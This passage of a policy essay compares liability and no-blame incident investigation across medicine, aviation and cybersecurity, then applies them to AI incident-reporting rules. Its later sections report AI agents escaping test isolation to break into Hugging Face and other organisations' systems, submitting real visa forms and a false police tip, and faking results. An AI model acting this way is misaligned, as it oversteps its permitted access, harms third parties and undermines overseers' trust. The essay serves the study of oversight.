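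The case also bears on the fourth premise. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but that a specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla said it hadn't known it still had the data. The plaintiffs learned how the car had behaved because they had a lawsuit and money to pay an expert.

### Evidence that liability helps

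The most encouraging example comes from anaesthesia. In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists faced high insurance premiums and were often sued over patients who had died or suffered brain damage. Their professional society persuaded insurers to let doctors read the files of closed malpractice claims. The files contained medical records, testimony and expert opinions, and came from many hospitals, each of which would have seen only a few such accidents.

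In 1990 Robert Caplan and colleagues reported on the first 1,541 claims. About a third involved breathing problems, and most of those had one of three causes: inadequate ventilation, a breathing tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe, or difficulty inserting the tube. Doctors usually checked the tube's position by listening to the patient's chest, but in about half of the misplaced-tube cases where this check was recorded, they wrongly concluded from the sounds that the tube was in the windpipe. The test could be fixed, because a device that detects carbon dioxide in the patient's breath is much more reliable. Around 1990 the society's standards began to require one.

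This search for faults was much like the ones on OLMo, and it would have been far harder without the lawsuits that created the files. Still, it is hard to say how much liability contributed. Anaesthetists had been studying near-accidents through confidential interviews since the 1970s, and monitors were getting better and cheaper. Claims files also can't be used to work out how often accidents happen, because nobody counts the operations that went well. In 2006, Frederick Cheney and colleagues found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had fallen since 1975, but that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors.

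The doctors could also read the files only after the cases had closed, when speaking openly about what went wrong could no longer cause anyone to lose a lawsuit. Insurers paid for accidents at many hospitals, which gave them a reason to cooperate that a single defendant lacked.

Across medicine, the evidence for deterrence is weak. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020, and most found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used a natural experiment in American military hospitals, where service members could not sue but their relatives could. Doctors spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, and those patients did no worse on any outcome the researchers could measure. However, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable harm in hospitals rose after five states capped malpractice damages.

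These results are weaker evidence about AI than they may seem, because malpractice law satisfies the third premise poorly. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Doctors also carry insurance, and their premiums often depend more on their specialty and location than on their own record. A large developer that pays its own damages would bear the cost of each award more directly.

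Small aircraft provide a closer comparison, since they are products. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in private planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents then became less likely. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans. But the manufacturer of an 18-year-old plane can do little to improve it, so the change moved the cost of accidents to owners, who still had some control. The maker of a hosted AI model can alter it for every user overnight, which suggests that the maker should bear the cost of its errors.

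### Evidence that liability hinders

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and the technicians who investigate breaches, about what companies do after hackers break in. American law lets companies keep some communications with lawyers, and some documents prepared for a lawsuit, from the other side. Companies therefore have a lawyer hire the technicians and control their work.

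To preserve that protection, lawyers often told the technicians not to recommend improvements, limited their direct contact with the company's engineers and restricted who could read the findings. Sometimes the lawyers told them not to write a report at all. These practices intensified after 2020, when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a technical report on its breach. The engineers who have to repair the system may then get only an oral summary of what went wrong.

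Interviews can't measure how many later breaches this caused, and some companies no doubt repaired their systems anyway. But the study describes in some detail how the fourth premise failed. Although the companies had good investigators and strong reasons to avoid another attack, the threat of litigation kept findings from the people who needed them. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting an investigation's findings whether or not a lawyer is involved, so that companies no longer have to run investigations through lawyers.

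AI developers face a similar temptation to stay quiet about faults. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is useful information for anyone who builds on its models. Edelson PC cites this admission as proof that the company knew of the danger and kept selling the product. The state attorneys general likewise cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving its agents. These are legitimate uses of evidence, and hiding a danger would be worse, but companies' lawyers have probably noticed that admissions can be used this way. OpenAI did publish its account of the goblins in 2026 while a dozen suits were pending, but that disclosure carried little legal risk because nobody had sued over the goblins.

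### Rule 407

American law has long tried to keep the fear of lawsuits from discouraging repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a defendant takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the claimant can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. One reason is that a repair is weak evidence of past fault. As the English judge Baron Bramwell observed in the nineteenth century, the fact that the world grows wiser doesn't show that it was foolish before. The other is that people might put off repairs if juries could treat them as admissions of fault.

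The rule's protection has gaps. A claimant can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The rule limits what a jury hears, so lawyers can usually obtain documents about the repair before trial. Many federal courts also hold that the rule covers the change but not the investigation that led to it, so a company that adjusts a reward weight without recording why is better protected than one that records its reasons.

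A larger problem for AI is that the rule covers only repairs made after the injury in the case. Suppose a developer fixes a flattery fault on 1 June, but a company that built its product on the old version keeps running it. A user whom the old version harms on 3 June can use the fix to prove that it was defective, while a user who lost money in May can't. With hundreds of millions of users and constant updates, almost every repair comes before somebody's injury, so the rule protects developers much less than it protects a shop that repairs its stairs.

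State courts have their own versions of this rule. California's covers negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court refused to apply it to strict liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a dangerous design unchanged, and risk countless more lawsuits, just to keep a jury from hearing about one improvement. The Raines' suit in California state court includes a strict liability claim, so they may be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence on that claim. The court's reasoning is plausible for a defect that causes many similar, visible injuries, but less so for subtle harms, which victims might never trace to the product unless a repair alerted them.

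### Developers, deployers and users

The second premise holds unusually well for developers. They can change a hosted model without recalling anything, although they can't change copies of an open model that others have downloaded. The first premise holds in part. OpenAI could examine its reward signals, but it took dozens of training runs to establish the diffuse cause in Olmo 3. Strict liability has an advantage here because it gives developers a reason to do that work when no court could have told them to.

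The third premise depends on the kind of harm. A death leads to a lawsuit over a sum large enough to justify retraining a model. A slightly worse answer given to ten million people harms each of them too little to be worth suing over, and many patients whom the health algorithm ranked too low would never have known it. Financial losses fall between these cases because victims notice them but often have no product liability claim. The fourth premise is the most doubtful for developers, because the best evidence about the source of an error is usually a document that they chose to create.

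Companies that deploy AI systems can find and change what they control, such as system prompts, filters and the documents an assistant consults. Liability for a bad instruction should lead them to fix it, since the repair is cheap and quick. If the fault lies in the model's training, they can only complain, add a filter or switch to another supplier. Holding them liable still helps if they can recover the money from the developer, but a small firm may have signed a contract that prevents this. The EU directive partly avoids this problem by letting the injured person claim directly against the maker of a defective component, which can include a model.

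Users already bear any loss they have no legal claim for. As with the private pilots, this gives them a reason to be careful, and an adult about to invest his savings can reasonably be expected to get a second opinion. But he can't examine the reward signals, and an assistant that flatters him also makes a second opinion seem unnecessary. A 16-year-old in crisis is even less able to take precautions. Leaving the loss with users may change how some of them use an assistant, but it doesn't give anyone who can retrain the model a reason to do so.

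## Investigation without blame and the duty to report incidents

A lawyer who tells a technician not to write up a data breach protects the company in court, but leaves its engineers knowing less about what to fix. Civil aviation has the same conflict, but its investigators write down what they find, and the law restricts how anyone can use it afterwards. A *no-blame investigation* is an inquiry whose legal or stated purpose is to prevent future incidents, not to find guilt or liability.

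### How aviation keeps inquiry and punishment apart

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigation must be separate from any court case or disciplinary hearing. States must not allow cockpit voice recordings or witness statements to be used for other purposes unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations. Prosecutors may still bring charges, but they largely have to gather their own evidence.

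American law also bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages. The board applies this to its own findings and its "probable cause", but not to its investigators' factual reports. A bereaved family's lawyer can therefore show a jury the flight recorder data, but not the board's interpretation of it. The NTSB also lets manufacturers' engineers take part in its investigations but excludes their lawyers and insurers, which is nearly the reverse of how American companies investigate data breaches.

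NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood the controller's clearance, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but TWA had not heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report near misses, but many were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead and removing the names. The FAA does not fine or suspend a pilot who reported an inadvertent violation within ten days, though it can still record the violation. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

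In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported himself. He clipped the corner of restricted airspace in California because another radio call had blocked the part of a message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". No accident followed, so no accident investigator would have heard of it without his report. The fault lay in the wording and the shared radio channel, since a more careful pilot would have heard the same partial message.

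Pilots choose what to report, and NASA generally doesn't check their accounts. The number of reports therefore doesn't measure how common a mistake is, though even one report can reveal that the mistake is possible.

### What safety scientists count as a cause

One reason to leave blame out of an investigation is to get people to talk. Another, according to safety scientists, is that searching for a guilty person tends to produce a poor explanation.

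In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason distinguished *active failures*, the mistakes of the people closest to an accident, from *latent conditions*, the weaknesses that designers and managers had built in beforehand. In Tempe, Vasquez's looking away was an active failure, while the one-second pause and the decision to use a single operator were latent conditions. Someone reviewing the software could have found the pause months earlier, even though nobody can predict when a particular operator will look down. Reason did not rule out blame, but he thought it was inappropriate if a similarly trained person in the same situation might well have done the same thing. Research on people who monitor machines suggests that many operators would also have stopped paying attention, though not all of them would have streamed a television show, as Vasquez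 did.

In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, Sidney Dekker treats "human error" as the start of an investigation. The investigator has to work out, without hindsight, why the action made sense to the person at the time. For example, when OpenAI's managers approved the flattering GPT-4o update, they had good test results and a few testers who thought something felt slightly off. An investigator who starts from what the managers knew will ask why the launch process had no way to give a vague worry much weight, whereas one who starts from the later scandal will see the testers' remarks as decisive.

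Nancy Leveson, an engineer, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen without any part failing. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the legs jolted the touchdown sensors as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software met its written requirements, and the sensors reported a real jolt. Leveson would ask which constraint the system should have enforced (keep the engines on until touchdown) and why none of the engineers, managers and reviewers responsible for it had done so. Of the safety theories, hers best fits a misspecified objective, because an investigator looking for a broken component would find none.

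In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the anaesthetist Richard Cook called it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute a complex accident to a root cause. Hospitals and power stations have many layers of defence, so a disaster happens only when several small failures combine, each necessary but none sufficient on its own. In Cook's view, people single out one failure because they want something specific to blame.

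Searching for the wrong objective behind an AI system's error can make sense even if Cook is right. A fault only has to be a feature whose change would prevent the error, and a system can have several. Swapping the preference labels in Olmo 3's data nearly removed its sycophancy, which is just as useful to know even though other conditions were also necessary. Developers can also test an explanation by retraining the model, whereas a surgeon can't repeat the operation. Cook's warning applies better to the wider incident, which may also involve problems that correcting the training data won't fix, such as an open network connection, a missing alarm or a manager on holiday.

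Investigators' findings also depend on their method. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared eight Swedish investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). Each manual assumed a model of how accidents happen, which directed investigators towards some kinds of cause and away from others. They later interviewed 22 investigators and found that many inquiries stopped at causes for which a remedy was already available. Stopping there is efficient, but the list of recommendations can then look complete because nobody pursued the causes that were hard to fix. Security specialists investigating a runaway AI agent will probably find the misconfigured network, but they are less likely to ask what the agent's training had rewarded.

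### Why a safer ward may report more errors

The best-known evidence that people report less when they fear blame comes from Amy Edmondson's 1996 study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She had six months of data on medication errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, collected from patients' charts and staff reports, and surveys of how well each unit's nurses worked together. She expected the better teams to have fewer errors, so the study at first seemed to have gone wrong when the data showed that they had more.

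Edmondson suspected that the better teams were simply more willing to talk about their mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, visited the units and interviewed the staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected error rate, which was about ten times higher in the highest unit than in the lowest. Nurses in the open units described errors as normal and worth discussing, while nurses in other units expected trouble if they admitted one.

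Suppose one ward makes 40 errors and reports 30 of them, while another makes 60 and reports only 6. A manager who judges the wards by their reported errors will punish the safer one, which would also teach both wards to report less.

The study covered only eight units and had no independent count of actual errors, so the open units may have made more errors as well as reported more. It doesn't show that patients in the open units were safer. But it is a good reason not to rank hospitals, or AI companies, by how many incidents they report.

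### BlueCruise, a poor design with no defect

In March 2026 the NTSB announced its findings on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways while the driver supervises. Skores described the findings for CNN in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March another Mach-E, speeding in Philadelphia, hit two stationary vehicles and killed their drivers. Neither the driver nor the automation in either Ford braked or steered away.

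The driver in San Antonio was probably looking at a navigation screen, and the driver in Philadelphia was intoxicated and using a phone. Investigators looking for someone to blame could have stopped there. The NTSB listed the drivers' overreliance on the automation as a contributing factor, but it also criticised Ford's implementation of the technology and the federal government's regulation of it. The driver-monitoring system had missed glances away from the road. The recommendations went to Ford, the Department of Transportation and the federal road-safety regulator.

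Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with everything the NTSB found, since it means that the cars behaved as Ford had designed them to, and the NTSB objected to the design. A camera that follows the driver's eyes measures a proxy for attention, and it can work perfectly while the driver is not paying attention. Leveson's approach covers such cases because investigators examine whether the whole system kept an alert person in charge, which it did not in these crashes.

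The case also shows the limits of a no-blame inquiry. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and Ford promised only to give them "serious consideration". People who sue Ford can't put the board's conclusions before a jury, so they have to use their own experts to prove again that the design is weak. Skores notes that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often can't report the crash properly.

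### Objections to leaving blame out

The families of the dead may reasonably feel that a list of recommendations is not enough. Defenders of no-blame inquiries reply that courts remain free to act, and Pennsylvania prosecutors did charge the Philadelphia driver. This is mostly right, but protecting an inquiry's evidence from use in court can weaken a case that deserves to succeed. Aviation's practice of granting immunity in exchange for reports also may not suit companies. A pilot who reports a hazard has a personal interest in the repair because she will fly through the same airspace next week, while a company that reports a fault may mainly want the immunity. A reader commented on CircleID that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone's report, whereas an overseer of AI companies may see only what the companies volunteer.

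The FAA's immunity covers inadvertent violations that pilots report promptly, but not deliberate ones. A similar compromise for AI developers could protect prompt reports of unexpected failures, while leaving a company open to penalties if it knew of the danger and didn't report it. Dekker warns in *Just Culture* (2007) that someone still has to decide which acts were excusable, and staff will speak freely only if they trust whoever decides.

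Another objection is that people tend to explain their own accidents in ways that favor themselves. The NTSB depends on manufacturers for technical knowledge, and *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND study the board commissioned, warned that the prospect of lawsuits could influence what they contributed. Removing liability altogether would reduce this temptation, but a company would still have its reputation and its share price to protect.

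Investigators may also never publish their findings. Final reports appear for only about half of the accidents investigated under Annex 13, according to an official of the airlines' trade association quoted in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). China has still not published its final report on a 2022 China Eastern crash. The usual excuse is a shortage of expert staff, though some cases are politically sensitive because investigators suspect someone crashed the aircraft deliberately. Other countries can't learn from an unpublished investigation, even if it followed the no-blame rule.

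### The rules for AI incidents

*Incident* has several legal meanings in AI, and the meaning chosen determines which errors anyone investigates. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting schemes in nine safety-critical industries. The schemes differ, among other things, in whether a regulator receives the reports, whether near misses count and whether reporters can stay anonymous. Governments and companies have made very different choices for AI.

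| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | What cause the reporter must state | Who investigates | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities; providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one; the code of practice for general-purpose models adds a root-cause analysis | The provider, and authorities if they choose to | Confidential handling, no immunity |
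| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | None | The law names nobody | Exemption from public-records requests, no immunity |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Companies behind self-driving vehicles owe the regulator safety information | None in advance; finding it is the inspectors' job | Government inspectors | Inspectors do not establish blame, but police and courts still can |
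| White House demand | AI companies, to the task force and those affected | None announced | Nobody named | None announced |
| SAFE (draft) | Members, to the exchange and those affected | Facts first; later reviews look for failures in models, safeguards, tools and human operations | The company, with analysis by the exchange | Confidentiality, no legal safe harbour |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. They don't have to report near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. The provider must also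 investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later search for the causes. This need not delay a software repair, because the provider can keep a copy of the faulty version. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025.

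SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The report need only give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether the company was using the model internally. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York has adopted the same definition.

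The UK comes closest to aviation's approach. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors whose purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises and demand evidence, so they don't depend on a company's goodwill. The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for many driving offences while the vehicle drives itself, so someone in Vasquez's position would be less likely to be prosecuted. But the Act applies only to vehicles that can drive safely without a human watching the road, which excludes BlueCruise because it needs a supervising driver. The government has planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

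The American federal government has moved fast since the summer, but mostly without binding rules. In September 2026 its AI framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), demanded that companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", which a government spokesman said was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The demand came with no stated way of checking compliance and no penalties, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said a week later that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force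 the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027.

On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their main new term, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The agencies also define near misses. If an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, they treat its actions as instructed, so a case like EchoLeak would not count as a control incident. Excluding these attacks helps an investigator who is looking for a wrong objective, but it also means someone must determine part of the cause before deciding whether the event was an incident.

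Companies have made their own proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through an alliance of more than 120 organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August, describes confidential reporting of AI security incidents and near misses, with analysis "focused on learning rather than blame", and gives NASA's system as its model. Members would send a first report within four business days and an update on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also preserve prompts, tool calls and other records investigators need.

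The comparison with aviation mixes two institutions. An Nvidia manager told Axios that the software around an agent is like a flight recorder. But flight recorders serve accident investigators with legal powers, while NASA's reporting system relies on what pilots write. SAFE would have the records and offer confidentiality, but it would have no such powers and offer no immunity. It also has no counterpart to NASA. Accascina objects that governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers" and that the plan includes no international public institution. He wants individual reports kept confidential and the lessons made public, as NASA does. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance.

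### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

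No existing law produced an independent inquiry. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research group GovAI, California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The UK's inspectors deal only with vehicles. SAFE, which its backers proposed two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, would have counted the breach because a model accessed another organisation's systems without permission, but OpenAI, as a non-member, would have had no duty to report it there.

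OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is much better than a company investigating alone, and the statement about redactions is unusually clear. Still, the investigation depended on OpenAI's permission, and six days is very little time to trace a behaviour through training. By comparison, the researchers who found the cause of Olmo 3's sycophancy had the data and trained dozens of models.

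The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since gone further, asking for outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The access it wants would let investigators change one thing at a time, which is how the best diagnoses of AI systems have worked, though Cook might object to the phrase "root cause".

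### Anthropic revises its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have been offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

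In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original records, changing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. One model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It concluded that it should not have used Claude's own statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

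Both explanations are partly right. Anthropic still believes that isolating the tests properly would have prevented the incidents, so the network connection was a fault, and it was easy to fix. But a company that accepted only the first explanation would have closed the connection and released models with the same tendencies. The first explanation was also more comfortable for Anthropic, though Anthropic may have favored it out of haste as much as self-interest.

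Anthropic then looked for the source of the biased reasoning in training and found no definitive cause. The behaviour appeared in records from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the practice tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more training tasks about alignment reduced it. In simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 case, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often, but still at rates Anthropic finds concerning. The company has only a hypothesis about why newer models do better.

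Preparing for an outside inquiry helped Anthropic find a fourth incident before the inquiry began. The company had agreed to give METR wide access, and while assembling records for METR in August, its staff found a set that their first search had missed. The incident, from January, was in that set. They then extended the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found no other incidents as serious.

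In October Anthropic disclosed milder cases. One model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. The department processed none of them. On 18 July another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not tell the police about it until October, and they called the delay "unacceptable", The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

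Most of that delay was in detection. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, puts the time to detection at 72 days. Anthropic told the police within about eleven days of finding the tip. Deadlines in the EU and California start when a company learns of an incident, so even if the tip had been serious enough to count, a 15-day limit would not have made anyone look sooner. A company that rarely examines its logs can easily meet such deadlines because it learns of few incidents. Rules that required regular searches, or counted the deadline from the incident itself, would fix this.

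The police website had marked the tip as spam, so without Anthropic's search nobody might ever have known about it. This matters for the argument that publicity can replace regulation. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, praises two small organisations, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, for publishing accounts of a test in which AI agents had tried to break into Epoch's website. No regulator had asked them to. Neely thinks each behaved well because it was certain the other would publish. That incentive exists only when the victim notices the incident. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, until Reuters made it public.

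TechRadar counted roughly 30 such cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. Edmondson's hospital research is a reason not to rank the companies by these figures. Anthropic's total is partly a result of searching hundreds of millions of records, and the police and the White House publicly criticized the company after it disclosed what it found. Some of that criticism was deserved, since the delay was long and the victims were real. But other companies will have noticed that Anthropic was embarrassed because it searched.

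### What would make reports more useful

GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would have covered both the Hugging Face breach and the visa forms. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to identify which agent did what, rules on the data developers must keep, and checks that developers carry out their repairs. It suggests piloting safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

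The safe harbour is the hardest part to get right. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that candour makes a report useful to engineers, but also to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Buie-Moltz (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, fears companies will hide weaknesses if a report automatically brings punishment. But if nothing in a report could ever be used as evidence, a company could keep damaging facts out of court by reporting them.

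The NTSB's rule offers a compromise between these. Lawmakers could keep an investigator's conclusions about cause out of damages suits while leaving the underlying logs and test results available to both sides. An engineer could then write that a reward signal had probably caused the behaviour without a jury seeing that conclusion, and an injured person could still obtain the data and hire an expert to study it. Developers would still have an incentive to avoid collecting the data, so the safe harbour should be combined with GovAI's proposal to specify what they must preserve.

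The voluntary federal practices already include some of this. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should keep the model's parameters and the test environment as far as an investigation needs them. Investigators can then repeat the event and change one condition at a time. To find out where the tendency came from, they would also need the training data and reward records, which no current scheme reliably gives to outsiders.

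These schemes would also miss many of the errors that a wrong objective causes. The man with the business plan suffered no physical injury, and the assistant that flattered him did not break into any system or escape its controls, so his case probably meets none of the current definitions. A health algorithm that ranks patients by cost might count in the EU as a breach of fundamental rights, but only after someone had done the kind of analysis that revealed the problem. The US standards agency, NIST, is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm without a security breach, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For now, a developer would most likely learn about the man's lost savings from a complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper.
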